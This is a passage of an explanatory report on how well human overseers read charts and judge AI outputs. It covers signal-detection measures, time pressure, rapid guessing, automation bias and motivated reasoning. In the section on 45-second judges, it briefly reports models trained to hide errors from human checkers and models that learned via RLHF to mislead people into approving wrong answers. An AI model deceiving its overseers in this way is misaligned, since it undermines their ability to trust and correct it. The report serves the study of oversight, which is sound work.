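where ln is the natural logarithm. With 19 good outputs for every bad one and a d′ of 1.5, a k of 5 gives a c of about 0.89. That is close to the second overseer's threshold. If k is 19, the best c is 0, and an overseer should flag about 77% of bad outputs and 23% of good ones. Both overseers would then be too lenient. Teaching them to read charts better would not necessarily change that, and telling them what a miss costs might.

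In Graphionale, the graphs for visual puzzles appear to have lowered the hit rate and raised the false alarm rate. Both changes reduce d′, so if they are real, people's discernment got worse. For verbal puzzles, both rates appear to have risen, which makes the result harder to interpret. If people who read text caught 50% of the wrong answers and rejected 10% of the right ones, the changes in the table would raise d′ from about 1.28 to about 1.5. If they instead rejected only 1% of the right ones, the same changes would lower d′ from about 2.3 to about 2.2. Without the actual hit and false alarm rates, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from better discernment and how much from greater suspicion.

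d′ is also hard to estimate precisely without a fair number of bad outputs. For an overseer with the first set of rates, a test with 10 bad outputs and 20 good ones would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.6. With 100 bad and 200 good, the interval would shrink to about 1.2 to 1.9. If she catches every bad output in the test, the z of her hit rate is infinite, so testers usually add half a hit to her hits and one to the number of bad outputs before calculating the rate. They do the same with her false alarms and the number of good outputs.

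### Whether comprehension scores predict decisions

People who understand a display may not make better decisions with it, though one would expect them to. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) raise this concern in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Proxy tasks, such as forward simulation, stand in for the real decision, and subjective measures are ratings.

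Of the three newer experiments, the one by Truss and colleagues collected only ratings. Fichtel and colleagues collected ratings and test scores, but their participants had nothing to oversee. Wang and colleagues collected ratings and decisions, but they asked people to rate their understanding and did not test it. They also mention a study by Delarue and others in which people found graphs more usable and intuitive than another kind of explanation, although text sometimes led to better tested understanding. Together, these studies are decent evidence that ratings are a poor guide to both test scores and decisions. They don't show how test scores relate to decisions, because none of the three experiments gave the same people both a comprehension test and something to approve or reject.

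People can sometimes make good decisions with little understanding of the AI. The AI-written text about the circuit board cites an experiment in which heat maps raised the share of faulty boards that inspectors caught from 82% to 93%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty boards caught and the share of good boards passed, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. These figures imply that false alarms fell from about 5% to below 1%, and that d′ rose from about 2.6 to about 4. An inspector could get this benefit without knowing anything about how the model works, because the heat map shows her where to look and she can see for herself whether a component is missing.

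The overseer of the patched agent, by contrast, has no board to look at, and her chart is most of what she knows about the agent. If she misreads the cut-off axis, she has nothing else in front of her to correct the mistake. Comprehension scores should therefore matter most where overseers cannot check the output directly, though this prediction still needs testing.

Even where understanding matters, its link to decisions may look weak. Suppose 100 overseers take a comprehension test on a chart and then approve or block a release. Of the 60 who pass, 45 decide correctly, compared with 20 of the 40 who fail, which is no better than chance.

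People who passed the test were 25 percentage points more likely to decide correctly than those who failed, a difference that would matter to an employer. Yet the correlation between passing and deciding correctly is only about 0.26, and a study would need roughly 115 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Of the 65 people who decided correctly, 20 had failed the test, so a correct decision is weak evidence that the person understood the chart.

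Two overseers can understand a chart equally well and still decide differently because one of them minds delays more. Scoring their decisions against a single right answer can therefore mistake a difference in priorities for a difference in understanding. A better study would have each overseer judge many outputs, then compare her comprehension score with her d′, which measures how well she distinguishes faulty outputs from sound ones. Her criterion, or how readily she flags an output as faulty, will depend partly on how bad she thinks it is to miss a faulty one, which no chart-reading test measures.

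A correlation between test scores and good decisions also wouldn't show that understanding improves decisions. Careful people probably do better at both, whether or not understanding itself helps. To find out, researchers would have to change people's understanding, for example by giving a random half a corrected version of a misleading chart, and see whether scores and decisions both improve.

Researchers would also have to check whether the order of the tasks affects decisions. An overseer who has just answered a question about how much the patch reduced unauthorised actions has probably looked at the axis, and may decide differently because of it. To check for this, researchers can test half the participants before the decision and the other half afterwards. If the first group decides better, the questions themselves have helped. That would be useful at work, but in a study it would make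 decisions look better than they are when nobody asks the questions.

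## What time pressure does to understanding and to its measurement

An overseer who understands a chart after two minutes may misread it if she has only ten seconds. If she takes a comprehension test with no time limit and then works in a hurry, her score will overstate what she understands on the job. A time limit makes the test more realistic but a low score harder to interpret, because she may have run out of time rather than misunderstood.

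### Deadlines, workloads and haste

A deadline limits the time for a single decision. If an agent asks for permission to delete some files and the request expires after 60 seconds, the overseer has 60 seconds even if she has nothing else to do that day. A large workload limits her total time, but she can choose how to divide it. With 40 reports to review in eight hours, she has an average of 12 minutes per report, but she can spend an hour on one and skim several others. An overseer may also hurry when nobody requires it, for example because she is bored or her employer pays her by the case.

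A large workload can make full reading impossible. Jyu and colleagues worked with agent records that averaged about three million characters, or very roughly half a million words. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026), people who had 90 seconds to read a text read about 166 words a minute. At that speed, an average record would take about 50 hours to read.

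The right remedy also depends on why someone is rushing. A longer deadline won't help if they are bored, nor will better motivation if they have 50 hours of reading to do by Friday. Experimenters can separate the causes by holding one fixed while they vary another. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (2026) gave people 1.75 seconds to respond to each chart, with or without a second task. The deadline was the same in both conditions, so any difference between them reflects the extra work.

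### Speed and accuracy

People can read only a little faster when they have to. The reading study gave 39 people 30, 60 or 90 seconds per text. With 30 seconds, they read about 192 words a minute, only 16% faster than with 90 seconds. At those speeds, a reader gets through about 96 words in 30 seconds and 249 in 90. The hurried readers also skipped more words (39% compared with 31%) and looked back at earlier text less often.

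Time pressure also affects how well people read charts. *At a Glance* (2018) showed people a line chart for between 50 milliseconds and two seconds, then tested what they had seen by having them choose between two charts. Accuracy rose with viewing time, and time mattered more when the line was more complex. Overseers normally have much longer than two seconds, so these results don't show how much they would misread under time pressure. But a shortage of time probably harms their understanding of complicated displays more than simple ones.

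Time pressure may reduce understanding most when a chart is misleading. Anyone who glances at the patch chart will see a large fall, but it takes longer to notice the cut-off axis.

Most of the architects whom Öney and colleagues tested with Mini-VLAT said that time pressure had made them answer wrongly or not at all. These are self-reports, and it is more comfortable to blame a time limit than one's own reading. The researchers conclude that testers have to decide case by case whether to set a limit. The decision is fairly easy when testing overseers, because they already work under a time limit.

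A worked example shows what a limit does to a score. Suppose a test has 40 questions with four options each, and people have 20 minutes. One reader needs nearly a minute per question. She reads 20 of them, gets 90% of those right, and guesses the other 20 in the last 40 seconds. Her expected score is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575

or 23 out of 40. A second reader spends 30 seconds on every question, misunderstands many of the displays, and also gets 23 right. The correction for guessing can't separate them, because it turns 57.5% into 43% for both.

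Without a time limit, the first reader would score about 90%. An employer who saw only that score would expect her to misread one display in ten. If the job allows 30 seconds per display and she works the same way, she will correctly understand 45% of the displays she has to act on. She needs more time or fewer cases. The second reader needs clearer displays or training, and extra time might not help him.

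### Rapid guesses

Response times easily distinguish the two readers. She spent about 58 seconds on each of 20 questions and two seconds on each of the rest, while he spent 30 seconds on each question. A two-second answer is a rapid guess, because nobody can read a question and a chart that fast.

Response-time effort summarises this as a single number:

response-time effort = questions answered at a plausible reading speed / all questions

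Hers is 0.5 and his is 1. On the questions each had time to read, her accuracy is 90% and his is 57.5%.

The order of the guesses also helps identify the cause. People who run out of time tend to guess in a burst at the end, whereas people who are not trying guess throughout the test. If her 20 guesses had been scattered among the other questions, haste would be a better explanation than the deadline.

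All this depends on the time threshold below which an answer counts as a rapid guess. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) used five seconds for every question, which is simple but doesn't allow for some questions taking longer to read. It also cites a common rule for discarding students whose response-time effort is below 0.9, which would exclude our first reader. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* discusses thresholds of 10%, 15% or 20% of the average time for each question. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a rule that takes 10% of the average or ten seconds, whichever is lower. For a question that takes 30 seconds on average, that gives three seconds.

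Other methods use the answers as well as the response times. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that sorts the answers from fastest to slowest and tracks the running share of correct answers. The method sets the threshold at the last point where this share crosses the level expected from guessing.

This method assumes that rapid answers are random, which is doubtful for misleading charts. A person who glances at the patch chart and picks "three quarters" is answering quickly but not guessing. On such questions, fast answers could be wrong more often than random ones.

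Holopainen and colleagues propose choosing the threshold that makes speed most informative about correctness. When a share p of answers is correct, the uncertainty about any one answer, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is 1 when half the answers are right and 0 when all are right or all are wrong. The method splits the answers into fast and slow at each possible threshold, then subtracts the average uncertainty of the two groups, weighted by size, from the uncertainty of all the answers together. The best threshold is the one with the largest difference.

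Suppose 200 people answer a question. Of the 40 who take under four seconds, 10 are right, and of the other 160, 128 are right. Overall, 69% are right, so the uncertainty about whether a given person is right is 0.893 bits. Splitting people at four seconds leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty in the faster group and 0.722 in the slower one. The weighted average is 0.740, so the threshold provides 0.153 bits of information. Now suppose that 40 of the 160 slower people answer in four to ten seconds, and that 32 of them are right, the same rate as the rest of the slower group. A ten-second threshold would group them with the guessers and provide only 0.061 bits, so four seconds is the better threshold.

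The method can also use which option each person chose instead of whether it was correct, so it does not have to assume that rapid answers are random. But Holopainen and colleagues warn that the best split might reflect something other than guessing, such as a difference between fast, weak readers and slow, strong ones. They also note that with fewer than about 100 people, everyone may give the same answer, and then no method that relies on the answers will work.

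This method therefore can't be used for a chart that one overseer will see once. Testers could instead ask a few colleagues to read the question and the chart as fast as they can, and set the threshold slightly below the fastest time.

### What response times miss

A time threshold misses people who skim but don't answer quickly. Suppose a third reader takes 12 seconds per question but only reads each chart's title and looks at its tallest bar. With a threshold of three seconds, his response-time effort is a perfect 1. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* acknowledges that it may have flagged only a fraction of the answers given without real effort.

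Long response times aren't good evidence of careful reading either. The quantum computing students could leave the page during the survey, and an overseer can answer the phone while a chart is on her screen. *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving* (2026) explains that researchers have mostly used only extreme response times because time reflects more than effort.

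Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, point out that response-time effort suits multiple-choice questions that people must answer before they can move on. Many overseers can leave a case in their queue and return to it later, so the time between opening a case and deciding it may include breaks and work on other cases.

An employer could enforce a minimum time, for example by disabling the "approve" button for the first ten seconds. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* evaluates an intervention of this kind in testing. Even if this increased effort, a ten-second threshold would no longer identify people who hadn't read anything, because everyone would pass it.

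Wrong answers can identify some overseers who skim. If an overseer takes 12 seconds and answers "three quarters" to the question about the patch, her time and specific answer together are more useful than her time or score alone.

Education researchers remove rapid guesses from test data to get a better estimate of what students know. Removing them from a test of overseers could discard the behaviour the employer is worried about. If an overseer approves half her cases in two seconds each, her accuracy on the other half is a poor measure of how safe the system is. Testers should report accuracy both for all answers and for those given at a plausible reading speed.

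### AI advice under time pressure

Overseers often see a display and the AI's recommendation together, so time pressure may affect both how well they read the display and how much they rely on the recommendation. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports two early experiments on this.

Participants chose one of five medicines for each of a series of imaginary aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of rules. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. With half a mark for an inferior medicine, the AI alone would score 70%. Some participants saw the advice at once, and some saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. Others got no advice, or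 a random mix of these arrangements.

In the main experiment, all 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time was up. They could go over the 60 seconds, so the experiment tested the effect of a visible clock rather than an enforced deadline.

| Advice | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Over-trust, no timers | Over-trust, timers |
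|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Before own answer | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| After own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Over-trust here means the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed, which Swaroop and colleagues call overreliance. When the advice came first, the timers raised over-trust by 18 percentage points. The scores reflected little of this change. They fell by only three points, partly because following an inferior recommendation still earned half a mark, and partly because the AI was usually right.

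When the advice came after people's own answers, over-trust rose by eight points, though this could be due to chance. With timers on screen, over-trust was clearly lower than when the advice came first, but people took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. At these average speeds, someone working for 20 minutes would finish about 29 puzzles with the advice first, gaining 22 marks and losing 8. With the advice second, she would finish 22, gaining 17 and losing 5. Giving the advice first is better if unfinished cases do more harm than mistakes. For many overseers mistakes do more harm, so giving it second is better.

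An exploratory analysis suggests that whether the advice comes first or second matters most for people who tend to follow the AI. On hard puzzles with timers, they scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came second. Other people scored about the same either way. People who followed more bad advice in the first half of the session also tended to follow more in the second half, so an employer might be able to identify early who needs slowing down.

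An earlier experiment with 159 people had a less clear result. Each person worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without timers. When the advice came first, over-trust was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that chance could explain. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed, which may have hidden the timers' effect. Swaroop and colleagues think these people had learned to work quickly and kept doing so, though practice could also have made them faster. If the researchers are right, overseers who have worked under time pressure may keep rushing after it ends.

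### Automation bias in pathologists

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied time pressure in professional work. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to do a routine task: estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later the experts did it again with an AI's estimate on screen, along with visualizations of the cells it had detected. In both sessions, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

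The researchers looked for automation bias, which they defined as giving up a correct judgement because of wrong advice from the AI. They counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Automation bias occurred in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%. In another 29, an expert gave up a wrong judgement because of correct advice.

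The denominator of the 7% includes all the cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the figure is not a rate of over-trust. The 7% may also include some changes that the AI did not cause, because the study had no group that repeated the task without AI. An expert who says 27% one week could easily say 23% two weeks later without any advice.

Automation bias was no more frequent under time pressure, occurring in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But with so few cases, the study could easily have missed an increase of three or four percentage points, or about half the rate without the countdown.

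When automation bias occurred, estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the countdown made the bias more severe. But each average comes from 19 cases, and the errors varied widely. A rough 95% interval for the difference is −4 to 21 points, so chance could explain it.

The study's other measure is anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination:

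final estimate = constant + w₁ × expert's first estimate + w₂ × AI's estimate

Without the countdown, the weights in the final estimate were 0.57 for the expert's first estimate and 0.41 for the AI's. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. If an expert first said 20% and the AI said 40%, the AI's estimate would contribute 16.4 points to the final estimate without the countdown and 19.2 with it. A second measure of reliance, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, and this rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

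Some of this apparent anchoring may have another cause, though. The AI's estimates and a fresh look at the image both provide information about the true percentage, so the AI's estimates would get some weight in the model even if the experts had never seen them. If the countdown made the experts' first estimates noisier, those estimates would predict the final ones less well, and more of the weight would shift to the AI's estimates. The second measure has a similar weakness, because an expert who ignores an AI estimate of 40%, but whose own estimate drifts from 20% to 28%, scores 0.4 for reliance.

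The study is decent evidence that rushed experts' answers end up closer to the AI's, but weaker evidence that the AI's advice is the reason. Repeating the task without AI would have shown how much of the effect came from the advice.

The AI also seems to have helped overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, but participants always used the AI in the second session, so practice may have contributed. Rosbach and colleagues also warn that pathologists at work face a backlog of specimens rather than a ten-second countdown. A pathologist with a backlog can set aside a difficult slide and come back to it, which the participants could not do.

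### Why findings about haste and reliance conflict

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) refers to "robust evidence" that it does, and uses this to check a new measure of reliance, which should be higher for 20 people who had one hour to build a web application with AI tools than for 20 who had four. But one of the studies it lists, by Swaroop and colleagues, found a clear increase in only one of two experiments, and only when the advice came first. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it.

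Part of the explanation may be that rushed people do whatever is quickest, which is to copy the AI's advice if it is on the screen from the start, or to keep their own answer if they have already given one. This fits an experiment by Cao and colleagues, described by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people answered before they saw the advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the AI, while giving them less time to study the case beforehand had no consistent effect.

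Haste probably has no single effect on how much overseers rely on AI, because the quickest action depends on how their employer has set up the work. If one click approves a release and blocking it requires a written reason, haste will probably increase over-trust. If requests lapse when nobody responds, haste will probably increase under-trust, because good requests will expire unread.

The studies also measure different things. Under time pressure, the pathologists did not abandon more correct judgements, but their estimates moved closer to the AI's. This is possible because an estimate can move from 40% to 50% without crossing the 25% threshold. None of these measures shows whether time pressure lowered people's d′ (their ability to tell bad outputs from good ones) or only changed their criterion for rejecting an output. Hurried readers may also rely more on what they already believed,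 which could move their judgements towards or away from the AI's.

### Judges with 45 seconds

Developers have also tested whether people can check an AI's written reasoning under time pressure. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether answers to school maths problems were correct. Each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions and was not told which judgements were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements, an average of more than 200 per person, and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

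The judges could reliably tell whether the original model's solutions were correct. After the researchers trained the model only to get the right answer, it solved more problems, but the judges checked its solutions more slowly and less accurately. A second training method also rewarded the model for writing correct solutions that a much smaller model accepted. The judges checked this version's solutions about as well as the original model's, but it solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correctness.

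Kirchner and colleagues also reported that people got worse at spotting errors in solutions by a model trained to hide them. This is weak evidence, from a pilot they describe as potentially flawed. It had only ten judges, who had a minute per solution. They saw solutions from successive stages of training in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results.

The main experiment measures only whether people can check a solution in 45 seconds. With five minutes, the judges might have fully understood the harder solutions. They were also paid for completing the task rather than for accuracy, so some may have hurried regardless of the time limit. The comparison between models is still fair because the judges worked under the same conditions throughout.

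Approval that people give under a time limit becomes more hazardous when developers use it for training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness.

Some later research replaces the human judges with language models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones. It also notes that the method of Kirchner and colleagues is designed to produce legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. Model judges make such experiments much cheaper, but their performance is weak evidence of what a person can check in 45 seconds.

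### Accuracy at several deadlines

A test with a single time limit can favour the wrong display. Psychologists often describe the trade between speed and accuracy with a curve that starts at the level of guessing, rises quickly, and then flattens:

accuracy = c + (m − c)(1 − exp(−(t − s) / τ))

- c is the accuracy expected from guessing.
- m is the accuracy that people reach with unlimited time.
- t is the time available, and s is the time before reading helps at all.
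- τ (tau) is how slowly accuracy rises after that.

Suppose an employer is choosing between a detailed chart and a simple one, using questions with four options. On both charts, reading starts to help after five seconds. People eventually reach 90% accuracy with the detailed chart, with a τ of 20 seconds. The simple chart leaves out some of what they need, so they reach only 75%, but its τ is five seconds.

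| Time limit | Detailed chart | Simple chart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 39% | 57% |
| 30 seconds | 71% | 75% |
| 60 seconds | 86% | 75% |
| 2 minutes | 90% | 75% |

An employer who tested people for two minutes would choose the detailed chart. But if overseers have only 20 seconds per case, they will answer about 59% of such questions correctly with that chart, compared with 73% with the simple one. With a misleading chart, accuracy at the shortest viewing times may be worse than guessing.

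Testers should report accuracy at several time limits, including the time overseers actually take. Employers can get that time from records of past decisions, but an average may hide the periods when overseers are most rushed. If overseers typically take a minute but make a quarter of their approvals in less than ten seconds, the test should include both limits. At each limit, testers should also report how many questions people guessed or left blank, and report over-trust and under-trust separately.

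Randomly assigning each person to a single deadline is safest, because people who start rushing may keep rushing, but it takes more people. With 25 people at each deadline answering 20 questions each, the accuracy at one deadline has a standard error of at least two percentage points, so the test could detect the 18-point gap at ten seconds but not the four-point gap at thirty seconds.

If the pressure at work comes from a large workload, the test should impose a workload too. Testers could give each person 40 cases and 20 minutes and let her divide the time herself. A good overseer might spend ten seconds approving each of 35 routine cases and almost three minutes on each of the five that look suspicious. A 30-second limit per case would prevent this.

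## Readers who want a particular answer

An overseer with plenty of time may still misread a chart because she wants it to show a particular result. A manager who has promised customers a launch date will hope the patch chart shows an improvement, and so will an engineer whose reputation depends on the agent. A colleague who dislikes the agent may hope for the opposite.

There is little evidence from overseers with stakes like these. Most relevant experiments are about politics, where researchers can easily find people who want opposite answers to the same question, and the findings may not apply to overseers. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that a mistaken belief about gun control does a citizen almost no harm, because one person's opinion changes no policy, but that disagreeing with friends may end those friendships. An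 overseer's mistake can put a faulty agent into service, so she has a stronger reason to get the answer right. But she feels the effects of a delay immediately, while the agent's failure may come months later or not at all.

### Four causes of one wrong answer

Suppose an accurate chart shows that unauthorised actions rose from 4.8% to 5.2% of runs after the patch, and an overseer who wants the release says they fell. She could have arrived at this answer in several ways:

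- She had a reasonable prior belief. Nearly all earlier patches worked, so she assumed she had misread the chart.
- Her perception was biased. She expected the taller bar to be the "before" bar and read its label that way.
- She put less effort into unwelcome evidence. The title mentioned a successful patch, and she stopped there. If it had mentioned a failed one, she would have checked every number.
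- She was responding expressively, which means knowingly giving a wrong answer to show support for a side. She saw that the rate had risen but did not want to say so.

The prior belief may be quite sensible. Suppose nine patches in ten help, and a quick look at a chart gives her the right direction three times in four. If her quick look suggests that this patch did harm, the probability that it actually helped is

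(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

The reader is right to doubt her first impression, but she should look again before answering. A test can reduce this problem by asking what the data show instead of whether the patch works.

The causes need different remedies. Clearer labels help with biased perception, and more time or a simpler display may help with effort. Neither helps when an overseer understood the chart but misreported it.

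### Swapping the labels

To measure the effect of wanting an answer, researchers need to vary whether the right answer is welcome while keeping the difficulty the same. Kahan and colleagues did this with a table of results from a fictional experiment on a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream got better less often (223 of 298, or 75%) than people who did not use it (107 of 128, or 84%). But many people compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who did not, or with the 107 non-users who got better, and conclude that the cream works. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts lead to the wrong answer.

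Other people saw the same table with the two column headings swapped. In that version, 25% of cream users got better, compared with 16% of the others, so the cream helped, although the shortcuts suggest it did harm. Both versions require the same arithmetic.

Two further versions used the same numbers for cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns counted cities where crime rose or fell. Swapping these headings changes which side the right answer suits. This is a crossed design: each side gets both versions, so the right answer suits half the readers. The result of interest is the congeniality bias, a term that Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) use in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*:

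congeniality bias = accuracy when the right answer is welcome − accuracy when it is unwelcome

Testers need readers on both sides of a question. In an invented example with the patch chart, half the readers want the release and half distrust the agent. Within each group, half see data in which the patch helped and half see data in which it did harm.

| Accuracy | Patch helped | Patch did harm |
|---|---|---|
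| Readers who want the release | 80% | 50% |
| Readers who distrust the agent | 70% | 60% |

A tester who looked only at readers who want the release would report a bias of 30 points. But the version in which the patch helped is easier for everyone, by 20 points on average. Across both groups, accuracy is 70% when the answer is welcome (the average of 80% and 60%) and 60% when it is unwelcome, so the bias is 10 points. One version can be much easier than the other even when both use the same numbers. Kahan and colleagues found that a person with average political views and average skill with numbers was 26 points more likely to be right when the table showed that a gun ban had increased crime than when it showed a decrease. They had not expected this difference, and suggest that many people on both sides thought a ban would not work.

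A crossed design cannot separate wanting an answer from expecting it, because people who favour a gun ban usually also believe that bans reduce crime. Tests of overseers could separate the two by assigning the stake at random. If half the participants earn a bonus when the release goes ahead and half earn one when it is blocked, the two groups start with the same beliefs on average, so any congeniality bias comes from the bonus. Such a test would probably understate the effect of real stakes, because a small bonus matters less to people than their careers.

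### Motivated numeracy

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave each of 1,111 US adults one of the four tables to test whether people who are good with numbers are less biased. If political disagreement about evidence comes from poor understanding, skilled readers should disagree less. But if people reason in ways that protect their standing in their group, skill might make them better at it.

59% of people got the task wrong. When the task was about a skin cream, three quarters of those in the top tenth for numeracy (skill with numbers) were right, and political views made no meaningful difference. When it was about a gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth were right, and political views made a large difference. The congeniality bias was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 among people with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues call this pattern motivated numeracy.

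They attribute this to uneven effort. People stop at a shortcut if it gives the answer they want. Otherwise they look harder, but only those who can compare the proportions find the right answer. The results broadly fit this account. High numeracy raised accuracy by 21 to 32 points when the right answer was welcome, and by a statistically unclear 3 to 11 points when it was unwelcome. If people had picked the answer they liked without looking at the table, numeracy would not have helped even when the right answer was welcome.

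A simple model shows how much of the pattern could come from uneven effort. Suppose everyone attempts the full calculation 75% of the time when the shortcut gives an unwelcome answer and 25% of the time when it gives a welcome one. Of those who attempt it, 90% of skilled readers and 50% of less skilled readers succeed. Everyone else gives the shortcut answer, which is wrong.

| | Right answer welcome | Right answer unwelcome | Congeniality bias |
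|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled readers | 67.5% | 22.5% | 45 points |
| Less skilled readers | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25 points |

These invented numbers reproduce both gaps, even though the two kinds of reader are equally inclined to stop early. In this model, the gap is wider among skilled readers because they are more often right when they try, so a wider gap does not prove that they are more biased. They are also more accurate on both kinds of item, so an employer should not conclude that numerate overseers are worse.

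The 20-point difference between the two gaps was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 36 points.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, reported that they found motivated reasoning in general but failed to replicate the extra bias among numerate people. Kahan objected that their sample was too small, and too uniform in politics and numeracy, to test his result. The blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* prints the email exchange, and a commenter there puts the sample at 55 people.

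Sloman accepted that the study had few conservatives and did not repeat any specific experiment of Kahan's, but he stood by the report because each participant had done more tasks. That gives a better estimate of how each person reasons, but it cannot make up for having so few conservatives. Kahan's argument was stronger, and he and Peters also reported successfully repeating their own experiment with 1,596 people.

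Larger studies by other researchers have given the finding less support. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, gave 746 people, mostly British, a table about either a skin cream or the effect of a strict immigration policy on radicalisation. Participants again showed the congeniality bias on the immigration policy, but it was not clearly larger among numerate people. This is weak evidence against Kahan and colleagues, because the researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but ran short of money. If their estimates were about as noisy per person as the original ones, they had only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points.

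Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, did not find the extra bias either. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also found "no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning" in a large random sample of the US population. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) reviews the disagreement and describes the science as unsettled.

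The congeniality bias has held up across topics and countries. It is now doubtful that the bias is larger among numerate people, and any difference is probably well below 20 points. The safest conclusion for overseers is that skill with numbers does not reliably protect against the bias.

### Knowingly wrong answers

A wrong answer in these experiments might not be a misreading. In January 2017 the White House claimed that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults, showing them an unlabelled photograph of each crowd (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017). Half had to say which photograph came from which inauguration, and the other half which one contained more people.

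| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Nonvoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inauguration is which? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photo has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

People who had not seen the photographs before could reasonably guess wrong on the first question. The answer to the second question was visible in the photographs, but about one in seven Trump voters still picked the smaller crowd. Schaffner and Luks conclude that these people were expressing support for Trump.

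That is probably right for most of them. The 3% of nonvoters who answered wrongly give a rough idea of how many people click carelessly, which leaves about 12 points to explain. Some of those could be mischief rather than loyalty, but either way the respondents gave answers they could see were false. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, but smaller.

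These numbers do not measure how common expressive responding is elsewhere. The country was arguing about the crowd that week, and respondents lost nothing by giving a false answer. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes newer research suggesting that Democrats and Republicans sincerely disagreed about the economy after the 2024 election.

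People testing overseers can borrow the idea of asking a question that anyone who looks at the chart can answer. When a chart's "after" bar is clearly taller, they could ask which bar is taller. If overseers who want the release get this wrong much more often than those who don't, poor chart reading is an unlikely explanation. But the check will miss anyone who answers the obvious question honestly and distorts only the answers that matter for the release.

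### Paying for accuracy

Another way to look for expressive responding is to pay people for right answers, which gives those who know the answer but prefer not to say it a reason to do so. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found that both payments and on-screen appeals for accuracy reduced the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' reports of economic conditions. They suggest that many people treat factual questions about the economy as requests for an opinion unless they have a reason to do otherwise.

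Those questions were about facts that people might already know. With a table or chart, it matters when people learn about the payment. If they learn about it before they see the data, it may make them read more carefully, report more honestly, or both. Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, therefore announced the payment only after people had seen a table like Kahan's and could no longer go back to it, so the payment could not change how they had read the table.

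The payment still reduced the congeniality bias, so part of what looks like biased reading is biased reporting. People also showed little bias when they had to recall the numbers. But according to Chung and colleagues, the effect appeared among opponents of carrying concealed weapons and not among supporters. Some of the bias also shifted to how people judged the study, since those who were paid to report an unwelcome result became more sceptical of the study behind it. An overseer might similarly report correctly that a patch failed, then dismiss the test runs as unrepresentative.

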